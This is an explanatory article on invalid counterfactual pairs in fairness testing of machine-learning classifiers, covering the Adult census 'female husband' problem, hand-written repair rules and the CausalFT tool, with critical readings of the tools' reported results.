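# Invalid counterfactual samples in fairness testing and how they are repaired

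## What a counterfactual fairness test is and how its samples become invalid

A counterfactual fairness test checks whether a decision-making program treats a person differently because of a trait such as sex, race or age. The tester takes a record that describes one person, changes that trait (the protected attribute), runs the program on both versions and compares the decisions. If they differ, the tester counts the pair as evidence of discrimination. Software engineers have built tools to automate these tests since 2017, mostly for machine-learning models that judge loan applications, predict incomes or estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. However, the altered record may be invalid because it describes a person who could not exist, or someone who differs from the original person in ways that should affect the decision. Invalid pairs can make a fair model look biased or a biased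 model look fair, and researchers have tried various ways to detect and repair them.

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) gives a small example. A model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from their age, relationship, type of employer and occupation. For the record {23, 1, 3, 7}, where the last three numbers are codes, the model predicts no. If the age is changed to 33 and everything else stays the same, the model predicts yes, which by the usual definition means it has discriminated by age.

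To state that definition, write a record x as (a, z), where a is the value of the protected attribute and z stands for all the other features, and let f be the model. Then x is an individual discriminatory instance if there is a record x′ = (a′, z) such that:

- the protected attribute differs: a′ ≠ a;
- every other feature is the same: z appears in both;
- the decision differs: f(x′) ≠ f(x).

*Fairness Testing*, a survey by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) that has since been updated to cover a hundred papers, gives the same three conditions under the name causal fairness. None of them requires x′ to describe a possible person. The definition also leaves open how to count instances. Du and Chen count both members of a pair, so two such pairs make four instances, but other papers may count their totals differently.

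The test is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to know the right decision. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), who introduced the tool Themis in *Fairness Testing*, point out that equality of the two outputs serves as the oracle, which is the software tester's term for a way to tell correct results from wrong ones. Comparing pairs also catches discrimination that comparing groups misses. Suppose a bank's program lends to a random 30% of applicants of one race and to the 30% with the most savings among applicants of another. The approval rates match, but two applicants who differ only in race will often get different decisions.

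Real records seldom come in pairs that differ only in one protected attribute, so testers make the second record themselves. The word "counterfactual" covers two different procedures for doing this. One is the plain flip defined above. The other constructs the record the person would have had if they had belonged to the other group, and some of their other features might differ too. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "counterfactual fairness" for the second, but most of the test generators they list use the plain flip.

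### The Adult census data

Much of the evidence in this field comes from a single dataset called Adult, or Census Income, which holds 48,842 records of people in the United States. Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi deposited it in the public UCI repository in 1996. Each record includes the person's age, education, occupation, marital status, native country, sex and race, among other fields, and a "relationship" field gives their role in the household. The task is to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Software Unfairness Detection in Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Alharbi and Abbadeni (2026) reviewed 67 studies and found Adult in 20 of them, more than any other dataset.

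Features in the Adult dataset depend on one another, which causes problems for a test that changes only one of them. *TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) measures this dependence by mutual information, which is zero when two features are independent and grows the more one reveals about the other. For a two-valued feature such as sex, it cannot exceed about 0.69. Mutual information is 0.27 between sex and relationship, 0.12 between sex and marital status, and 0.10 between race and native country. Changing race therefore disrupts these dependencies much less than changing sex does.

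### Test generators and what they optimise

Themis fills in the unprotected features at random, varies the protected ones and reports the share of inputs on which the decision changes. Random search wastes most of its attempts, and later tools were designed to waste fewer. Aequitas (2018) starts from random inputs, keeps those that reveal discrimination and makes small changes to their unprotected features, on the hypothesis that discriminatory inputs lie close together. SG (symbolic generation) approximates the model near an input with a decision tree and solves for inputs that follow each branch. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018), which belongs to this line of work, reports that switching off the directed part of its search cut average effectiveness on four benchmarks from 43.9% to 25.2%. ADF (2020) works on neural networks and follows the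 gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, towards the boundary between the two decisions. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021), a later paper by ADF's developers, attributes a large reduction in attempts to the gradient. ExpGA (2022) uses an explanation method to choose promising starting records and then evolves variants of them with a genetic algorithm.

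Researchers rank these tools largely by how many discriminatory instances they produce. In *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023) ran four generators for fifteen minutes each on the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute. Aequitas produced about 10,400 discriminatory instances, ADF 18,200, and a successor named NeuronFair 21,600. Their own tool, DICE, produced 79,000, which is more than the number of people in the dataset.

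Nothing keeps a search of this kind realistic, because its score rises when a decision flips and carries no penalty for absurd records. Du and Chen put the number of possible records in KDD, a larger census table, at 4.13 × 10¹⁵. The table has fewer than 300,000 rows, so real people occupy less than one ten-billionth of the space. Elsewhere in that space, the training data hardly constrain the model, and its decisions may well be erratic. The local phase of the search may then add thousands more unrealistic records, because the near neighbours of a bizarre starting record are probably bizarre too. A tool such as Themis reports a percentage of all possible inputs, so a discrimination rate of 13% might describe a population made up mostly of people who do not exist.

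Chen and colleagues conclude that there is "no guarantee that the generated instances are legitimate and natural". As long as an input flips the decision, they observe, its makers count it as a success. Does this still hold? Alharbi and Abbadeni's newer survey puts the weight elsewhere: the gap they met most often was the quality of training data, in 27 of the 67 studies, and their caution about synthetic data is that it may oversimplify. The better evidence comes from recent papers on the generators themselves:

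- Kitamura, Amasaki and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Individual Fairness Testing with Data Validity*, report that many of the instances found by leading algorithms may be invalid, and argue that testers should count valid ones instead. They call their evaluation preliminary.
- *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) tries every combination of protected values, concedes that some of the results may be "unrealistic or imaginary", and patches them with rules of thumb.
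- Dahal and Kacker found in 2026 that fairness testers still simply flip the attribute. This includes the few whose tools take care to generate a natural record in the first place, so the care goes into the first half of the pair and the second half gets none.

So the survey's warning stands, though nobody has yet established how large a share of the reported instances is bad.

### Four ways a pair can be invalid

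"Invalid" can mean several things, and a pair that is sound in one respect may fail in another.

The original sample and its counterfactual may differ in more than the intended trait. For example, an image generator that darkens the skin in a portrait may also alter the hairstyle. If the classifier's output then changes, it is unclear whether the skin tone or the hairstyle caused it.

The altered record may describe someone who could not exist, such as a married seven-year-old or, after a flip of sex in Adult, a female husband. How often this happens depends on how strongly the protected attribute is tied to the other attributes. Dahal and Kacker mined each dataset for values that regularly occur together and checked the altered records against the resulting rules. In Adult, none of the 6,032 test records broke the rules when only race was flipped. In a synthetic table that they built with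 very strong ties, nearly all the records broke the rules when either race or sex alone was flipped. The result for a third dataset, on German credit applicants, is harder to interpret because only 45% of the flipped records passed even though sex has only weak ties there (0.04 at most). That table has 1,000 rows, 200 of them set aside for the test, so some of the rules may reflect chance patterns in a small sample. Such rules also record which combinations are usual, so a record can break one and still describe a possible person.

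The record may be far from any data the model was built for. Chen and colleagues mention a loan to a ten-year-old. The age is possible, but a bank's files contain no loans to ten-year-olds, and the model's output for one is a guess about a case it will never be used to decide.

Finally, the correct answer may have changed. Changing the patient in a question about abdominal pain from a woman to a man rules out ectopic pregnancy, so a model that gives the same answer to both versions may be wrong about one of them. The plain flip assumes that the change is label-preserving, meaning that the right decision stays the same. Galhotra and colleagues recognised the limits of this assumption. Discrimination in their sense is "not necessarily bad", since a program that recognises cats should discriminate between cats and dogs, and they leave the tester to choose traits that should make no difference.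 Du and Chen's small record is also a doubtful case. People of 33 do tend to earn more than people of 23, so a model that predicts income might be more accurate if its answer changed with age. Comparing the pair does not settle whether anyone should then use that prediction to grant or refuse something.

### Requirements that conflict

A pair often can't pass on all four counts. If a tester repairs an impossible record by changing the relationship field along with sex, the record becomes possible, but the pair now differs in two features. It therefore no longer fits the definition of an individual discriminatory instance, and either change might explain a different decision.

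Dahal and Kacker's results give some idea of how far repair moves a record from the original. Flipping one category moves it a distance of 1.41 on their scale. Their method, TabChange, uses the plain flip where ties between attributes are weak, and has a neural network rebuild the record to fit the new value where they are strong. For sex in Adult, the rebuilt records satisfied the mined rules 99.8% of the time, at an average distance of 2.75, roughly equivalent to changing nearly three more categories besides sex. An earlier type of network, used for comparison, satisfied the rules every time at a distance of 3.47, or about five more categories. The smaller distance favours TabChange, since Dahal and Kacker want only the "necessary" adjustments, but it doesn't establish that the adjustments TabChange made were the necessary ones.

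Realism also conflicts with coverage, and Galhotra and colleagues warned early on that restricting tests to real-world inputs can hide discrimination. A bank may care only about applicants who resemble its current customers, but a program that treats those customers evenly may still reject other people because of their race. Tests limited to realistic inputs would miss this fault, which would appear if the bank's customers changed. Sampling real people can also make a program seem to use an attribute it ignores. If the older applicants in a sample have larger savings, a program that considers only income and savings will approve more of them, and a comparison of approval rates will suggest that it favors older applicants.

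### Causes, proxies and generated records

To decide which features should change together with the protected attribute, a tester needs a model of what causes what, usually a causal graph. The graph has a node for each feature and an arrow from each cause to its effect. A mediator is a feature on the path between the protected attribute and the outcome. In Adult, one might draw an arrow from age to marital status and another from marital status to income. Marital status is then a mediator, so a tester who asks what a person's record would look like at another age has to let it vary. The graph does not show whether a decision may fairly depend on a mediator. It is also hard to obtain. Dahal and Kacker note that programs that infer a graph from data make mistakes, and that an expert often has to correct them.

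A proxy is a feature that lets a model infer the protected attribute without receiving it. The feature only has to correlate with the attribute and need not be an effect of it. Chen and colleagues cite Amazon's same-day delivery service, which in 2016 turned out to disadvantage neighbourhoods with many Black residents. Its model did not use race, but it used postcodes, which were strongly correlated with race. Proxies are a serious problem for the plain flip because a model may have a race field among its inputs and still rely mainly on the postcode. Flipping the race field then does not change the decision, so the pair passes the test.

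When no reliable graph is available, a tester can train a generative adversarial network to produce records that look like the real ones. It consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into artificial records, and a discriminator, which receives a mixture of real and artificial records and scores how likely each one is to be real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to separate the two kinds better and adjusting the generator to earn higher scores, until the artificial records are hard to tell from the real ones. This addresses the problem of records that are impossible or far from the data, but it does less to make the comparison valid. Dahal and Kacker point out that such a network starts from noise and has no mechanism for preserving a particular person's identity, so it may produce a plausible record of a woman who is the wrong counterpart for the man in the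 original record.

### Filters, repairs and two kinds of error

A tester who finds an invalid pair can filter it out or try to repair it. Monjezi and colleagues suggest rules for filtering, such as one that nobody below a certain age is married. A repair either changes the altered record further or pairs a record with a new one, as Du and Chen do with records from real data.

Both are attempts to avoid two kinds of error. A false positive is a pair that the test reports as discrimination and would not report if the pair were valid: the model refuses the married seven-year-old, say, and would have treated any possible pair alike. Monjezi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic counterfactuals inflate their own results in this way. A false negative is a pair that the test reports as fair although a valid version would show discrimination, as when the race field changes and the postcode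 does not. (Monjezi and colleagues use the term more widely, to include discriminatory inputs that the search never reaches.)

Both remedies can cause the errors they are meant to prevent. If a repair changes occupation to suit the new sex, the change in occupation alone may flip the decision, or it may cancel a difference that sex had made. A filter adds no new pairs, but it can still raise the reported rate of discrimination if the two decisions agreed in most of the pairs it removes. It can also remove records that could describe real people. In *FairLay-ML* (2024), students altered records by hand within real-world constraints, and some remarked that a separated person may still be a husband or wife. A simple rule about marital status would probably have removed that combination.

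## Census records in which changing sex leaves a female husband

The relationship field in the Adult data has six values: husband, wife, own child, other relative, unmarried, and not in family. "Husband" and "wife" also indicate the person's sex. Changing only the sex field in a husband's record therefore gives the model a female husband, a combination that was rare or absent in its training data.

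*FairLay-ML* attempts to measure how often such records lead to a wrong verdict. In the graphical tool of the same name, the user trains a model, generates test pairs by a method similar to that of Themis, and edits a pair's features to see whether the decision changes. One test case describes a Black man who works 80 hours a week as a cleaner. His relationship is "husband" and his country is unknown. The model predicts that he earns more than $50,000, the favourable decision. When only his sex is changed to female, the prediction drops below $50,000, so the plain flip reports discrimination. When "husband" is also changed to "wife", the prediction returns to above $50,000, so the tool's developers class the original report as a false positive.

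Changing only the sex field can also cause a test to miss bias. If a model ignores that field but scores husbands higher than wives, the difference appears only when "husband" is also changed to "wife".

### A review of 100 test cases

To measure how common the two errors are, the developers drew 100 of the generated test cases at random, adjusted by hand whatever other features seemed relevant, and compared the result with that of the plain flip. They report a false positive rate of 20.4%, a false negative rate of 27.5%, a true positive rate of 72.5% and a true negative rate of 79.6%. They do not give the counts, so those in the table are reconstructed from the rates. They are the only whole numbers adding up to 100 that yield all four percentages.

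| | Decision differs after adjustment | Decision is the same after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain flip reports discrimination** | 37 true positives | 10 false positives |
| **Plain flip reports none** | 14 false negatives | 39 true negatives |

Of the 49 pairs that showed no discrimination after adjustment, the plain flip had reported 10, a false positive rate of about a fifth. Of the 51 pairs that did show discrimination, it had missed 14, which gives the false negative rate. The true positive and true negative rates are 37 out of 51 and 39 out of 49. Someone working through a list of reported bugs would want the share of reports that are wrong, which is 10 out of 47, or 21%.

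On these counts, the unrepaired test misses more cases of discrimination than it falsely reports. This is a little surprising, because the usual complaint about impossible records is that they inflate the results. The totals are close, at 47 cases for the plain flip and 51 for the adjusted pairs, but 24 of the 100 individual verdicts are wrong. A tester who only wanted an overall rate might not notice these errors. Using the pairs to debug or retrain the model, however, would mean working from many bad examples.

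The difference between 14 and 10 is too small to rely on, though. If both errors were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided towards missed cases would occur about 27% of the time. The figures also come from one dataset and one protected attribute, and the developers call the evaluation preliminary. They judged by eye whether the pairs looked natural, and stated no criteria for which features to adjust. This matters a good deal because they treat the adjusted pair as the truth when scoring the plain flip. A reviewer who changed only the relationship field might get different rates from one who also changed the occupation or the working hours.

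### What seventeen students changed

The developers also gave the task to 17 undergraduate and graduate students in a class at the University of Texas at El Paso. Each student started with the record of a man who had received the favourable decision, changed the sex to female and looked for a version that would receive the unfavourable decision. They could change up to seven features, but the woman had to be realistic and as close as possible to the original man. Nine students succeeded, changing between two and seven features, including sex and relationship.

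Students then reviewed one another's altered records. All 12 reviews called the record valid, meaning that it fitted real-world constraints, but six said it was too far from the original, for example because someone had changed the level of education. The students therefore disagreed about whether the altered records were fair comparisons, and a rule against female husbands does not resolve that disagreement.

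Most of the students also tried changing the race to Black, which they expected to have a large effect while keeping the record valid and close to the original. But race is also a protected attribute, so if the model refuses a woman after both sex and race are changed, the pair is poor evidence of sex discrimination. The nine successes also can't be used to estimate how often the model discriminates, because the students were told to look for a refusal, much as a test generator does. Eight of them failed to find one even though they could vary seven features.

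### Rules written by hand

People cannot review each of the thousands of pairs that a tool produces. The simplest substitute is a rule that a developer writes once, such as "if sex changes from male to female and the relationship is 'husband', set the relationship to 'wife'". Such a rule runs quickly and needs no training data, and anyone can read it and object to it. However, rules cover only the links between attributes that someone has thought of. They also work better when a link follows from the meaning of the values than when it is only statistical. Sex and marital status are also correlated in Adult, though less strongly than sex and relationship, but no marital status is impossible for a woman, so there is no value for a rule to replace.

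Three other tools show what testers do with such rules in practice. Gang Tan and Saeid Tizpaz-Niari co-authored the papers on all three tools and on *FairLay-ML*, so the four papers are not independent and show how one group of researchers has handled the problem over several years.

The earliest is DICE (2023), in which Monjezi and colleagues try every combination of protected values for a record. Adult has 90 combinations, made up of two sexes, five races and nine age bands. If the record belongs to a husband, 45 of the 90 versions are female husbands unless a rule excludes them. They state that they already apply some common-sense constraints, but the only one they name keeps age within a valid range. They suggest that users could add an age limit on marriage, but do not mention a rule about relationship.

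Unrealistic versions may distort DICE's severity ranking as well as add false positives. DICE sorts the model's scores for all versions of a person into groups of similar scores, and its main measure of severity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups. In an example from the paper, 16 versions fall into five groups, with 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 members, which gives 2.3 bits. If the two versions in groups of their own described impossible people, removing them would leave three groups and lower the severity to 1.6 bits. Because a single unrealistic record with an unusual score counts as much as a group of eight plausible ones, invalid records could push a case towards the top of the list, where developers are supposed to look first. DICE also computes Shannon entropy, which gives small groups less weight, but its search maximises the first measure.

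HyFair, the tool presented in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, also looks for records whose outcomes split into many groups. It first uses a mathematical solver to find an input for which two copies of a neural network give different outputs, then searches for records with as many distinct outcomes as possible. The paper quotes a rule of thumb that a married woman cannot have the value "husband". As quoted, the rule does not specify a replacement value.

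A replacement seems hard to fit into the solver, because the equations require every unprotected feature to be identical in the two copies. A pair made of a husband and a wife would violate that requirement, so the rule could only remove husbands from the search. HyFair certifies a network as fair if the solver proves that no counterexample exists, so a model that did not use the sex feature but favoured husbands over wives would be certified.

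Impossible spouses probably don't explain everything HyFair finds. In one Adult model, outcomes varied especially widely in a region covering people who are not married to a civilian spouse and work at most 64 hours a week. This evidence is not quite conclusive, because marital status and relationship are separate fields, so an artificial record may still contain an unmarried husband.

Remi, the most recent of the three tools, goes furthest by making the correction part of the definition of a counterfactual. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines a counterfactual as a record in which the protected attribute changes along with any feature that has to change with it. Its standard example is "husband" becoming "wife". Remi labels each pair of original and counterfactual records by whether their decisions agree, fits decision trees to find the regions where they disagree,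 and blocks automatic decisions in those regions so that a person can review them.

A small hiring program in the paper shows why the second change can matter. The program gives each applicant an ethnicity score, a college rank and years of experience, and it adds 5 to the college rank if the ethnicity score is above 10. A lower rank is better. The program hires anyone whose rank is 5 or less or whose experience minus rank is greater than −5. An applicant with a rank of 16 and 12 years of experience has a difference of −4, so the program hires them. If their ethnicity changes and their rank rises to 21 as a result, the difference becomes −9 and the program rejects them.

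The code that makes the decision does not receive the applicant's ethnicity, so changing ethnicity alone would reveal no discrimination. When Akash and colleagues also changed the college rank, the decisions differed in 2,250 of 30,000 pairs. Another of their programs, a simplified score for the risk of reoffending, uses sex directly. Changing sex alone exposed 206 cases of discrimination among 6,908 people, all involving people aged 20 or younger with no more than three prior offences.

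The hiring example works well because the link between ethnicity and college rank is written in code that anyone can check, but no such code exists for the people in a census. For neural networks trained on Adult, Akash and colleagues rely on rules that come with the dataset's preprocessing. They acknowledge that "causal dependencies between features may not be fully known", so some of their counterfactuals may be invalid.

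As a precaution, one version of Remi leaves the altered records out of the decision tree's training table. This protects only partly, because the label on each original record still depends on the decision that its altered copy received. An invalid copy can therefore mark a valid record as discriminatory, and the tool may then withhold decisions from real people who resemble that record. On the first of the Adult models, using pairs from Themis, the blocking rules reduced the number of discriminatory instances from 7,173 to 4,111 but also blocked 1,323 inputs that the pairs had labelled fair. Akash and colleagues count the 1,323 as the drawback of blocking. If some of the 3,062 discriminatory instances that disappeared were false positives, they should be counted as well.

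None of the three papers measures how many verdicts its own rules change. Among these four tools, the only such measurement is the review of 100 cases in *FairLay-ML*.

### What changing both fields can hide or expose

It is unclear whether the cleaner's case is a false positive. The model did respond to sex, since the prediction fell when only that field changed. The training data may have included few or no female husbands, making the prediction erratic. In that case, no woman in the real population is worse off. But the model might also lower its predictions for women in general and raise them for wives by a similar amount. The two effects would then cancel out for a married woman, while an unmarried woman would get the full reduction.

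An invented scoring model makes the difference visible. An applicant needs 10 points, and every man in the example has 11.

| How the model scores women | Husband becomes female husband | Husband becomes wife | Unmarried man becomes unmarried woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 2 from all women, adds 2 for wives | 9, refused | 11, accepted | 9, refused |
| Subtracts 2 from female husbands only | 9, refused | 11, accepted | 11, accepted |
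| Ignores sex, subtracts 2 for wives | 11, accepted | 9, refused | 11, accepted |

The first two models give the same results on the plain flip and on the repaired pair. A reviewer who looked only at husbands would record a false positive for both, which would hide real discrimination in the first model. The last column shows the difference between them, and it is easy to obtain because changing an unmarried person's sex does not create an impossible relationship. The paper does not report the useful comparison for the cleaner, which would be between an unmarried man and an unmarried woman who do the same job for the same hours.

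In the third model, the repair reveals something that changing sex alone misses. The usual objection to a repaired pair, that it differs in two fields, is weak here.

Among the married people in Adult, the difference between "husband" and "wife" gives the model almost no information beyond their sex, and *FairLay-ML* itself lists the two words as a proxy for gender. The objection is stronger when a reviewer also changes the occupation or the hours, which are themselves quite informative about income. A tester can avoid some of the ambiguity by comparing two results, one with only sex changed and one with relationship changed as well, to see which field affected the decision.

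### Which marriages the rule allows

The rule against female husbands in Adult reflects both the meaning of the English word and how American statisticians counted families at the time. The Census Bureau defines a family as people who live together and are related by birth, marriage or adoption, and until 2014 it counted married same-sex couples as cohabiting partners. Adult has been public since 1996, when no American state issued marriage licences to same-sex couples. Its relationship field has no value for same-sex couples, so a partner in one most likely appears as "not in family", the same value a lodger or flatmate would have.

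If Adult contains a female husband, the row is more likely to be a recording error than a record of a woman married to another woman. The histogram of women's relationships in *FairLay-ML* shows nothing at "husband", although a few rows among thousands would be too small to see on the chart.

The rule is therefore a reasonable description of the training data. It also works for most women who are married to women today, because they would usually call themselves wives and the record does not contain the spouse's sex. But the model was trained on "wives" whom the census had recorded as married to men, so a repaired pair shows how it treats records like theirs. A same-sex couple's finances may follow a different pattern.

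The rule is harder to defend if applicants describe themselves, because some women may choose "husband" and a system that accepts their answer will have to make decisions about them. A filter would discard these records, and a repair would replace them with records of wives. The model's erratic output for a female husband would then affect a real applicant, so the plain flip that exposed it would no longer be a false positive.

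A developer who controls the training data can avoid the problem by merging "husband" and "wife" into a single value, "spouse". *FairLay-ML* describes a more drastic option, only partly built, that masks features that correlate strongly with the protected attribute. Neither option helps someone testing a finished model that still takes "husband" and "wife" as separate inputs.

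## CausalFT: repairing a pair by finding a new partner in real data

The rules in the previous section repair a record by changing it until it describes a possible person. CausalFT, which Du and Chen introduced in 2025, keeps the faulty record unchanged and searches real data for another record to pair with it. It also uses a narrower definition of a fault, under which a pair is invalid if its two records differ in anything besides the protected attribute, whether or not either record could exist.

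CausalFT wraps an existing test generator, such as ADF or ExpGA, and controls which features the generator may change. Adding it takes 50 to 100 lines of code. It is based on the idea that one unprotected feature often combines with the protected attribute to affect a model's decision. In a neural network trained on Adult, Du and Chen found that the effect of age varied a good deal with marital status but much less with education. A generator that changes both features equally often therefore wastes effort on education.

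### Choosing the companion feature

CausalFT first learns a causal graph from the training data with LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), which treats each feature as a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. If the noise followed a bell curve, a line predicting income from age would fit as well as the reverse, and the data would not show which was the cause. With noise of any other shape, the prediction errors are independent of the predictor only when the line predicts the effect from the cause, so LiNGAM can tell the direction.

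The protected attribute is the starting point of the graph and the outcome recorded in the data, y, is the end. CausalFT keeps the features that an arrow from the protected attribute reaches directly and gives each a score:

score = (θ / n²) · Σ_α Σ_β | P(y | do(a = α)) − P(y | do(c = β)) |

Here, a is the protected attribute, c is the candidate feature, and α and β range over their possible values. "Do" means setting a feature to a value by intervention, rather than observing people who already have that value. θ is the strength of the link that LiNGAM fitted between a and c, and dividing by n² presumably averages over the pairs of values. CausalFT computes the score on 100 random records, repeats this 20 times and takes the median. It then picks the feature with the highest median, which we can call the companion feature. For race in a dataset of law students, the companion feature is the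 LSAT admission test, with a score of 4.75 against 2.29 for the runner-up. In the Adult dataset, it is relationship for sex, native country for race and marital status for age.

The score is a slightly odd measure of whether two features work together. If the protected attribute has no effect on income and the candidate has a large effect, the difference inside the bars is often large. The candidate then scores well as long as θ is not small, even though the two features do not interact.

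The graph may also be wrong. LiNGAM needs numbers, so CausalFT gives it category codes, and a linear fit to the codes for marital status depends on the order in which the categories are numbered. In the graph for Adult, age influences marital status, which in turn influences gender, although marital status does not determine a person's gender. Du and Chen defend LiNGAM as stable. When they redrew the training data 1,000 times, two LiNGAM graphs differed by 1.6 edges on average, compared with 2.1 and 2.6 for the algorithms PC and GES. But an algorithm that drew the same wrong arrow every time would score perfectly on this test. Testing correctness requires a reference graph, such as the one that *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) obtained from experts for heart failure data, and CausalFT has had no such test on its eight datasets.

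Other work on Adult suggests that the choice of algorithm affects which causal paths are found. In *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025), PC found one direct and 32 indirect paths from age, sex and race to salary, while GES found two direct and five indirect paths. In *Causal Humility* (2026), Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues ran three discovery procedures on the same Adult features and found that a pathway visible in one graph could be absent or unresolved in another. They recommend reporting such disagreement as a result in its own right.

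However, CausalFT can tolerate a bad causal graph better than most causal methods. It uses the graph only to choose which feature gets special treatment during the search, and every pair must still meet the same strict definition of discrimination at the end. A wrong arrow may therefore waste search time, but it does not loosen that definition.

### A looser definition for the search

To separate out the companion feature, write a record as x = (a, c, w), where w stands for all the remaining features. With f as the model again, the strict definition becomes

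a′ ≠ a, c′ = c, w′ = w and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

During the search, CausalFT uses a relaxed version:

(a′ ≠ a or c′ ≠ c), w′ = w and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The relaxed definition covers every pair that meets the strict one and also admits two other kinds. In the first, both the protected attribute and the companion feature differ, so either could explain the change of decision. In the second, only the companion feature differs. For example, because of the "or", two 25-year-olds who work different hours and receive different predictions count as a case of age discrimination under the relaxed definition.

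Du and Chen accept such pairs temporarily to give the search more varied material. CausalFT draws a record from the held-out test data and builds a second one that may differ from it in a, in c or in both. The base generator then alters the features in w, usually making the same change to both records, until the decisions differ. It does not change a or c, which shrinks the search space. New values must lie within the range in the training data, so age stays between 17 and 90.

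### Two new partners for a broken pair

In the paper's main example, age is the protected attribute and hours per week is the companion. The two starting records have eleven values each. One has an age of 25 and an hours value of 7, and the other has an age of 11 and an hours value of 1. The generator changes the other nine values identically in both records. The resulting pair fails the strict definition because age and hours both differ, so CausalFT searches for a new partner for each record.

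| Record | Age | Hours per week | Other nine values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken pair, first record | 25 | 7 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 5, 9, 2, 3, 4 |
| Broken pair, second record | 11 | 1 | the same |
| New partner for the first | 17 | 7 | the same |
| New partner for the second | 13 | 1 | the same |

The first record now forms a pair with the 17-year-old and the second with the 13-year-old. These two valid pairs replace the broken one. The records in each pair differ only in age, and the model gives them different decisions. If neither record has a suitable partner, CausalFT discards both. It also looks for partners in the test data when a pair meets the strict definition but both of its records are artificial.

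The numbers are only illustrative. Ages 11 and 13 fall outside the permitted range, and the 13-year-old is supposed to come from real data that has nobody under 17. In the experiments, the companion for age in the Adult dataset was marital status.

In a second example, from a test of a neural network, CausalFT produced a separated man and a married woman who were otherwise identical but received different predictions. This pair can't show sex discrimination because marital status might account for the difference. CausalFT then found a married man in the test data who matched the woman on everything except sex, and the model's predictions for these two also differed. According to Du and Chen, no other method had found the original pair.

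### The experiments

Du and Chen tested CausalFT on eight datasets with two or three protected attributes each, 18 in all. They combined it with six generators and four models: logistic regression, a random forest, a five-layer neural network and a six-layer neural network. Each run produced 10,000 distinct test records. They used three measures of success, which makes 18 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 1,296 comparisons between a generator with CausalFT and the same generator without it. CausalFT did significantly better in 1,209 of them, or 93%.

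Only a third of these comparisons concern individual discriminatory instances. The rest use two measures of the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions, one covering everyone and the other only those whose true outcome was favourable. Du and Chen compute both on the generated records and count a larger gap as a success for the tester. But a generated record has no true outcome, and they do not explain where the one they use comes from. A wide gap in a population assembled by a search also does not imply a wide gap among real applicants.

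The gains in individual instances vary. In the paper's showcase example, NeuronFair with the six-layer network and gender in Dutch census data, the count rose from 3,020 to 3,440 per 10,000 records. For gender in Adult with the five-layer network, NeuronFair rose from 3,250 to 3,610, but EIDIG, another gradient-based generator, fell from 3,080 to 3,010 and ExpGA from 2,670 to 2,490. These counts measure how productive the search is. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) points out that such tests typically show that discriminatory instances exist but not whether a disparity between groups is statistically significant.

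To test whether causal analysis was worthwhile, Du and Chen replaced it with the ranking from FairRF, a bias-reduction method that chooses related features by correlation. CausalFT did better in 831 of the 1,296 cases and about the same in 432. The two methods chose the same companion for six of the 18 protected attributes, which account for exactly 432 cases, so CausalFT did better in nearly all the cases where the choices differed.

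CausalFT's advantage may not have come from causality, since a better measure of association might have done as well. FairRF uses Pearson correlation, which measures linear association and is poorly suited to category codes. For sex in the Adult dataset, it chose type of employer. CausalFT chose the relationship attribute. The mutual information values that Dahal and Kacker report would have led to the same choice without a causal graph.

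### How many pairs break and how many CausalFT repairs

The paper states that about 24% of the pairs CausalFT generated were invalid before repair and that it repaired about 81% of those. The detailed counts give a lower figure for invalid pairs. For gender in Adult with the five-layer network, an average run looked like this:

| | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generated without CausalFT | 2,614.9 | |
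| Generated with CausalFT, before repair | 4,314.3 | |
| Invalid under the strict definition | 649.0 | 15% of those generated |
| Repaired | 475.9 | 73% of the invalid pairs |

Across all 72 combinations of model and protected attribute, the share of invalid pairs ranges from 13% to 23%, and is about 18% when the combinations are pooled. The share of invalid pairs repaired ranges from 73% to 85%, in line with the stated average. Du and Chen say a sample is unlikely to go unrepaired, which is generous given that 15% to 27% of the invalid pairs are not repaired.

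The repair corrects a side effect of CausalFT's search, which created these invalid pairs by relaxing the definition. They can't be used to estimate how often ordinary fairness tests go wrong, because a plain flip can never produce a pair that differs in two features.

Most of the increase came from the wider search rather than from the repair. Before any repair, about 3,665 of the pairs in the table already met the strict definition, roughly 1,050 more than the generators found on their own.

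Counting pairs also exaggerates the gain. CausalFT raised the number of pairs in this setting by 65%, but the number of distinct discriminatory instances rose by 4%, from about 2,750 to 2,850 per 10,000 records, averaged over the six generators. One record can belong to several pairs, so many of the additional pairs probably involve records that the tool had already found.

### Where the exact matches come from

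To repair a pair, CausalFT needs a real record that matches an artificial one on every feature except the protected attribute. Adult has 45,222 usable records, of which about 13,567 are in the test data, and Du and Chen put the number of possible records at 4.81 billion. If the artificial records were spread evenly over that space, each would have about a one in 350,000 chance of having a real partner of the opposite sex. For age, which allows up to 73 alternative values, the chance would be about one in 5,000. Yet CausalFT repairs roughly three quarters of the broken pairs.

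Part of the explanation must be that the artificial records are not spread evenly. The search starts from a real record and changes one feature at a time, so it may not move far from it, and some profiles are common enough that real people share nearly every value. The counts also include only pairs in which at least one record already matches the test data, so broken pairs made up entirely of invented people do not lower the success rate.

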